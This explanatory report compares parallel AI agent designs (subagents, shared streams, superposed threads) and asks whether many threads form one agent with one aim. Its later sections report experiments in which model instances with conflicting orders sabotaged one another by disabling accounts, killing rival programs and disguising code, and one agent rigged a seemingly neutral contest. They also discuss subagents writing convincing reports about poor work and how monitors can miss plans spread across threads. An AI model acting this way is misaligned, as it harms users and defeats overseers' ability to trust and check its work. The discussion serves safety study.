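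| Design | What the threads share | When they communicate | Training needed | Largest scale shown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents | Usually the model's weights, plus any common files | When one sends a message or report | None to begin with, though reinforcement learning can help | About 10,000 agents | Briefs and reports lose information |
| Isolated branches | The weights and all or part of the earlier text | At the join | Usually about 1,000 example traces, often followed by reinforcement learning | About ten branches in a small model | Branches repeat work and wait for the slowest |
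| Mutually visible streams | The weights and one growing context | After every forward pass | None in some systems, thousands of examples in others | Ten streams in a 27-billion-parameter model | One context holds everything, including mistakes |
| Superposed threads | The weights and the same activations | Within a forward pass | Usually training to reason without text | Graph searches in small models | Cross-talk, and no clear separation between arguments |

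Companies have spent heavily on delegation to subagents, while most of the work on native threads comes from research groups using small models. This difference in scale makes delegation look more promising by comparison than it is.

### A forecast about trained delegation

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, August 2025) predicted that developers would gradually stop giving subagents fixed roles and elaborate prompts, and would instead train models to decide how many instances to start, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expected major announcements of such training within one or two years.

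The forecast rested partly on an analogy with step-by-step thinking, which users once had to request, until developers trained models to do it unprompted. Epoch AI also argued that the benefits of parallel work would grow as tasks got longer, and that laboratories with more computing power would use some of it to train instances to interact.

Kimi K2.5 followed in less than six months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* described a model trained "end-to-end" with three features, including "native multi-agent orchestration", which is delegation to subagents despite its name.

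OpenAI's "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 Sol runs four agents by default. It raised the model's score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws. The four agents also reached good scores sooner, but used more tokens. The gains are useful but smaller than the enormous ones Epoch AI thought possible on some tasks. One agent already scored around 90% on two of the tests, which left little room for improvement.

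Epoch AI's forecast was cautious, because the main laboratories were already advertising for multi-agent specialists at the time. Its prediction that rigid arrangements would disappear has only partly come true. A default of four agents is still a fixed number, and OpenAI says developers can make delegation more worthwhile by telling the model when to use it.

Coordination between equals has also progressed less than delegation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Training a parent agent to write better requests doesn't necessarily improve coordination between peers.

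Epoch AI limited its forecast to one or two years partly because later architectures might support parallel reasoning more natively. The experiments with streams make such architectures more plausible than they were in 2025, but the leading companies' announcements so far have been about delegation.

### When one loop is enough

Delegation is so easy to set up that developers can use it where it does no good. Diane Sarkis's *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026) advises companies to consider merging many of their subagents back into the main agent's loop. Companies often gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, until the system resembled their organisation chart. One company used a dozen specialist subagents for a single customer service, which made the service slower and its tone inconsistent.

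Sarkis recommends a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In comparisons across several companies, this design frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. According to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article on the advice, one customer's agent became about twice as fast. The customers are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how typical they are.

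This is weaker evidence against parallel threads than it may appear, because many of the subagents were routers, planners or specialists that handled a request one after another. Removing them cut handovers but not parallel reasoning. Sarkis still recommends subagents for parallel tasks that need fresh contexts, for agents whose contexts have grown large enough to harm their work, and for agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

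In its earlier guide, Anthropic recommends splitting work into parts that need different information. An agent that writes a feature should usually test it too, because it knows why it made each choice. Research on Asian and European markets can go to different agents, since neither needs the other's sources. Anthropic also warns that teams of agents often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation, and that their main benefit is thoroughness. The research system that cut search times by up to 90% was therefore a favourable case.

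### Combining the designs

An agent can combine the two designs. Each subagent could run several streams, for instance one that does the task and another that checks the work. Twenty subagents with four streams each would give the agent 80 threads. Closely related threads would share a context, and those with little in common would have separate ones. A server could still batch all 80, and a failure in one subagent would disturb only its own four threads.

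Streams could also help the parent, and Su and colleagues imagine a model with parallel streams as a continuously running coordinator. In the conference example, the parent could read that the hall is free only on Thursday while still writing instructions to the speakers subagent, and correct the instructions before the subagent sent an invitation. The parent would need streams only for messages, so the subagents' full reasoning wouldn't fill its context.

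Other hybrids keep the agents separate but let them share work sooner. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) arranges three agents in a chain, where each passes on its reasoning one step at a time instead of waiting until it has finished. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, a vote among four such chains was right 90.9% of the time and cost $2.75 per question. A vote among sixteen chains whose agents finished reasoning before passing it on had similar accuracy, 89.4%, but cost about twice as much, $5.46 per question.

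Agents can also pass on attention state instead of text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes several methods that let one agent reuse the KV cache another has built. Most require identical copies of a model. The paper's own method, CacheFuse, blends the caches of two different models after both have read the same prompt, and one of the models then writes the answer. Subagents that shared caches this way would still be separate instances, but they would lose much of the isolation that distinguishes them from native threads.

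## Whether many threads remain one agent with one aim

Twenty subagents that run four streams each make 80 threads, but they could reasonably count as one agent, twenty or 80. Mariven's claim depends on which count is right, because ten thousand people can already follow ten thousand lines of reasoning. A superagent would differ from them only if all its threads belonged to a single actor.

### Aim, information and control

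Threads have unity of aim if they all work towards the same goal and change their own tasks when those tasks interfere with that goal. They have unity of information if what one thread learns reaches the others in time to affect what they do. They have unity of control if something can start, stop and redirect them, and settle their disagreements.

Each kind of unity comes in degrees, and a system can have one without the others. The subagents planning the conference share an aim and have a parent that can overrule them, but they lack unity of information when one books the hall for Thursday and another, unaware of the booking, invites a speaker for Friday. Mutually visible streams have much more unity of information.

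Another approach, in Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), uses prediction to decide whether a group of agents, such as the departments of a corporation, counts as an agent itself. It borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The stance works well for a company that wants to enter a new market but badly for a crowd in a shopping centre. Kulveit doesn't regard this as a full answer. It also doesn't explain why some groups are predictable in this way. Unity of aim, information and control might explain that.

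One response to Kulveit sketches a mathematical version of the test. Suppose the venue thread and the speakers thread can each choose Thursday, choose Friday or toss a coin. The pair acts on a common goal if some way of scoring the four possible outcomes makes their joint choice better than every other joint choice. If both choose Thursday, a score of 1 for that outcome and 0 for the rest will do. If both toss coins, their expected score is

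$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(u_{TT} + u_{TF} + u_{FT} + u_{FF}\right),$$

where $u_{TF}$, for example, is the score for a Thursday hall and a Friday speaker. This average can't exceed the highest of the four scores, which the pair could get for certain by choosing those days outright. So no common goal makes the coin tosses the best choice. Each thread alone might still have a good reason to toss a coin, for instance if it thought the other was trying to predict and exploit its choice. Two purposeful threads therefore don't necessarily add up to one purposeful agent. But the test is very easy to pass, since two strangers who both happened to pick Thursday would pass it.

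### A chatbot, a research agent and a firm

A chatbot that serves thousands of strangers at once has the same weights and much the same manner in every conversation. It may be helping a tenant write to a landlord in one conversation and helping the landlord reply in another. Neither conversation can draw on the other, and nothing resolves conflicts between them. Even their apparent common aim, "help the user", refers to a different person each time. It therefore makes more sense to count these as many agents of one type than as one agent with thousands of threads.

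Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a different criterion in *Self-Manager*. In their research system, a main thread starts subthreads and keeps working while they run. After every action, the main thread gets an updated list of the subthreads with their tasks, running times and any results, and it can stop any of them. In one run, it stopped a subthread early after deciding that the subthread's task was no longer necessary.

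Most developers would call each subthread a subagent, because it has its own context. But Xu and colleagues classify the whole system as a single agent, partly because its loop works for any kind of task, but mainly because all the threads share one policy. A policy is whatever chooses an agent's actions, and here it is one language model.

Sharing a policy is a poor test of whether threads form one agent. The chatbot's conversations share a policy too, so they would also count as one agent. And if Xu and colleagues gave one subthread a cheaper model, the system would fail the test, although the subthread's task, its reports and the main thread's control over it would not change. That control is a better reason to call Self-Manager one agent.

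The agent's information is less unified than its control, but separate contexts did surprisingly little harm. Xu and colleagues had a language model list the useful facts in each subthread's context and check which ones reached the main thread. About 12% were lost. A system that worked on subtasks in one context and then condensed them lost 19%, and one that periodically summarised its whole history lost 25%. So a single context doesn't guarantee unified information if the agent has to keep compressing it.

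The parts of an agent can themselves be agents, as in a firm. Employees want salaries, promotions and free evenings, but contracts and managers direct enough of their effort towards common goals that outsiders can usually predict the firm's behaviour by treating it as one agent. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a firm run entirely by AI agents could seem aligned or misaligned depending on the notion of agency used. For example, every agent in a billing department might do exactly what it was asked while the firm as a whole overcharged its customers.

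### Split brains

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres. Afterwards, an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere that the other can't report. According to *Split brains* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry concluded that these patients have two conscious minds "running in parallel in the same cranium".

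The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence from split-brain patients. In the laboratory, each hemisphere responds separately to what it has seen, which doesn't fit a single mind. But the patients behave like anyone else in ordinary life, which is hard to square with two. He also found it implausible that the right hemisphere is an unconscious automaton, given how much it can do, or that a second mind appears only during experiments. He concluded that the ordinary idea of a single, countable mind may not apply to these patients, and that unity even in healthy people may be a matter of how well the brain's parts are integrated. If he is right, there may not always be a definite number of agents in a system of threads.

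Split-brain surgery seems to divide some abilities much more than others. Corballis (2010) found that patients' perception across the middle of the visual field is surprisingly unified, especially for elementary features. *Visual attention*, a review of research on how people select what they see, notes that experiments have often found attention to be indivisible except in split-brain patients.

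Split-brain patients still choose responses one at a time, however. In *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients*, Pashler et al. (1994) showed four patients a flash of light on one side of the visual field and then another on the opposite side. The patients responded to each flash with the hand on the same side, which confined each task to one hemisphere. All four showed interference very similar to that of healthy people, whereas the second response should have come without delay if each hemisphere could choose independently. Pashler et al. inferred that structures below the cortex, which the surgery leaves intact, help put the choices in sequence.

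The study included only four patients, but its result is hard to explain if the human bottleneck comes entirely from tasks sharing representations in the cortex, since these tasks used different hemispheres. It also suggests that control can stay unified even when information is divided. By contrast, copies of a language model have no common brainstem or anything else that forces them to take turns, so they can reason in parallel. They also stay separate unless a designer connects them, for example through a parent agent or a shared file.

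### Whether one mind is already many agents

Some writers think that even an ordinary mind consists of subagents. Sotala argues that no realistic mind could do without them. Training might remove outright contradictions between the part that thinks about engineering and the part that thinks about other people, but keeping them specialised would still be more efficient than merging them. Sotala also counts separate memory networks as subagents, and cites a hypothesis that they have to take turns sending evidence through a limited number of "pipes" to the place where the brain weighs a decision. On this view, human thought is serial because many subagents share those few pipes.

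Kulveit suggests that training may leave an AI with parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory, comparable to game theory, of how such parts relate to the whole. It would treat the whole and its parts as the same type of object, represent their intentions, and describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency while its parts lose it. People also have conflicting desires. Some suppress them in what Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship", while others look for arrangements that satisfy most of them. A good theory would define what it means for the whole to treat its parts fairly.

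A critic of Kulveit's proposal replied that several agents are a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. A mind has components with different abilities and tendencies, but calling them agents adds little. Other critics of subagent models propose a single planner that uses tools. A biologist who runs a program to predict a protein's shape is still one agent, and a future AI might similarly have one part with goals and many specialised parts without goals.

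The dispute is partly about what "agent" means. A memory network that supplies one consideration is an agent only in a very weak sense, because it makes no plans and takes no actions. The critics therefore have the better case about human memory, and probably about superposed threads. Their case is weaker for delegation, because a subagent that searches, judges and revises its plan for an hour is an agent by almost anyone's definition.

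### Why parts can work at cross purposes

If an agent's parts are themselves agents, they may pursue something other than what the whole needs. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) is named for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another or against the whole. Its example is an agent that builds houses and starts a subagent to build the stairs. If the subagent cares only about stairs, it might take timber that the floors need. But if it has to consider everything that matters about a house, it becomes a second house-builder, and the agent has saved no effort by dividing the task. To be useful, the subagent needs a goal that is narrower than the agent's goal but still serves it.

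It is also hard to ask a part to do something without rewarding it for only seeming to do it. A parent usually judges a subagent by its report, so the subagent can satisfy the parent by finding a suitable hall or by writing a convincing report about an unsuitable one. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that when people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about. Kimi K2.5's developers saw a mild case of this when rewards for parallel work encouraged the parent to start subagents that served no purpose.

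Cross purposes can also arise even if no one wrote a narrow goal. When developers can't specify how to do a task, they search for a system that does it well, as they do whenever they train a neural network. The search may find a system with its own goal, which matched the intended one in every case tested but differs elsewhere. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant advise against designs that are safe only if the whole can outsmart its parts.

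The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the post that this assumes the parts have long-term goals. Shah argued that people often pursue a subgoal for a limited time and with ordinary methods, as when Shah tries to write a good post without endlessly checking every word. Another commenter observed that a part can do little damage, however clever it is, if its output is narrow enough, for example if it can only choose which items to show a user. A third replied that limits don't remove the basic difficulty, because a parent that can't pass on its whole goal may still get the wrong thing from a part that stays within them.

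Under Self-Manager's standard instructions, a subthread must disregard anything outside its own task, as the stair-builder does. But it can only search the web and read pages, it can't start other threads, and the main thread can end it at any time. Giving subagents a narrow aim is fairly safe when their powers are just as narrow, but more dangerous when they can delete files, spend money or change one another's work.

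### The argument that copies share an aim

Copies of one model might seem to avoid this problem, because a parent that delegates to copies of itself isn't hiring strangers. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A model's weights determine what it tends to pursue in a given situation.
2. A parent and its copies have the same weights.
3. The parent gives each copy a task that serves the parent's goal.
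4. Therefore, each copy will pursue the parent's goal.

This is partly right. A human manager has to worry that an employee is lazy, resentful or looking for another job, but a copy starts its task with no such private history. If the parent is honest and careful, a copy in similar circumstances probably will be too.

But the first premise contains the words "in a given situation", and copies are rarely in the same one. They start with different briefs and then read different pages, so they may come to have different ideas of what matters. One may also read a malicious instruction that the others never see. Even identical instructions can produce opposed aims, as the tenant and the landlord show. Copies that are each told to "make sure my section gets enough space" will compete with one another.

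The third premise can fail because a brief may misstate the goal. If the parent asks for the cheapest hall when the organiser wanted a cheap hall near the station, even a loyal copy will search in the wrong part of town. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when there are many briefs. Suppose each of 1,000 briefs has an independent 0.1% chance of seriously misstating the goal. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

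Shared weights create the opposite risk, that all the copies will be wrong together. Suppose instead that one flaw in the model has a 0.1% chance of leading all 1,000 copies astray at once. The expected number of failures is still one, but the failures would be much harder to detect. A parent can detect one copy that disagrees with 999 others, but comparing copies doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, and a parent with the same weights may accept the mistake as correct. This is the same problem as correlated votes, applied to aims instead of answers. A shared aim is also reassuring only if it is a good one, since a parent inclined to deceive its users would have copies inclined to help.

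### Three copies with contradictory orders

Anthropic tested what happens when several instances of one model have incompatible goals. In each run, three instances had to translate the same Python server program, each into a different language. They worked from separate virtual machines on a fourth machine that held the program, and at first none knew the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

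Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs. One planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's scripts would not kill it.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

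More capable agents were not always more peaceful. Mythos-class models often locked the others out first, and some of their truces came only after they had undone the lockouts. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest was better than sabotage, but the losers abandoned their users' requests without the users' agreement.

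These runs show that shared weights aren't enough to give agents a shared aim. They are only partial evidence about the threads of one agent, because the researchers removed most of what would unite such threads. They gave the three instances contradictory orders, no parent, and no initial knowledge of one another. A parent that had started all three could have noticed the contradiction in its briefs or stopped two of the instances. The closest equivalent in a real superagent would be a parent that wrote contradictory briefs by mistake, perhaps hours apart, and then failed to monitor the results. The experiment suggests that the copies might then fight for some time before anyone found out why.

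### Copies that want the same thing

Other experiments by Anthropic came closer to threads with a common aim, but sharing an aim wasn't enough either. In one, four instances had to agree on the better of two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one instance favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents in a group wanted the same outcome, but failed to pool what they knew or to give it enough weight. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's puzzles had shown the same weakness in a much smaller model.

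In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's approach made sense if the others held back, but similar agents are unlikely to hold back when one of them doesn't. In a repeated game where players earn more by cooperating, the agents likewise all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

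A superagent also gets much less from having many threads if they all have the same ideas. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 chose the same name for their copy of the code. In a freer task, each agent in a group had to make something impressive. More than half wrote either a compiler or a program for drawing realistic light, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

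Appointing a leader didn't reliably unify control. In the game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours under one of three prompts, which let them form their own teams, prescribed the teams, or made one agent chief executive. The prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts over code, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a lot of shared work with a high rate of finished changes. The lead agent in the Fermat proof did much better with far more helpers, probably because a program could check every piece of their work, whereas the game-building agents had no way to check whether their game was fun.

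Similar agents with a common task can still search more widely by cooperating. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 programs. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents with assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The group had chosen where to look, built its own tools and developed specialities, so copies can develop useful differences if they have time and a place to communicate.

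### Whether anyone can read the threads

To check whether an agent's threads still serve its aim, a person can start by reading what they write. Subagents make this easier because they communicate in text. In the migration experiment, the agents' reasoning openly described a plan to disguise a program, even though the program itself was meant to hide that plan.

Large groups of agents can write too much for a person to review. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person over 3,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Even the 2.7 million messages they exchanged would take almost four working years at ten seconds each, and a supervisor with a few agents already spends much of the day reviewing. Other models will have to do most of the reading, but a monitor with the same weights as the agents may overlook the same things.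 A plan could also be spread over many threads, so that no single transcript looked alarming. Subagents' reports are shorter, but they contain only what each subagent chose to include.

Native streams might make it easier to see what an agent is thinking. An ordinary reasoning model uses its written reasoning mainly to solve the problem, so it may leave out a concern that doesn't help with the solution. Su and colleagues suggested that a model could express such concerns in extra thinking streams. They compared their models, which had eight thinking streams, with ordinary models from the same families, and used another language model to judge the results.

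| Model | Reasoning mentions possible monitoring | Mentions it only internally | Monitor identifies covert behaviour | Raises a relevant concern only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 37% | 37% | 30% | 7% |
| 8 billion parameters, streams | 84% | 58% | 43% | 42% |
| 27 billion parameters, ordinary | 90% | 78% | 26% | 6% |
| 27 billion parameters, streams | 96% | 74% | 44% | 44% |

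The last column comes from everyday situations in which the user puts pressure on the model and there is an objective reason for concern. The streams contained many concerns that the visible answer omitted, which a monitor could use. But the measure would also rise if the visible answers mentioned fewer concerns than before. The models had learned from invented conversations in which the thinking streams had assigned roles, so they may have been imitating a worried style rather than revealing what drove their answers. The samples were also small. For the larger models, the 95% intervals for the monitor's accuracy overlapped, at 14% to 38% without streams and 30% to 58% with them.

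Any method that depends on written reasoning would reveal much less about a model that could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

Superposed threads would be the extreme case, because they leave no text until the model produces an answer. In the graph search that Zhu and colleagues analysed, a researcher could still work out which points a continuous thought contained, because it contained only points. Researchers can also identify some concepts in the activations of ordinary language models, but with four superposed arguments they would have to work out which concept belonged to which argument, and whether all four still had the same aim.
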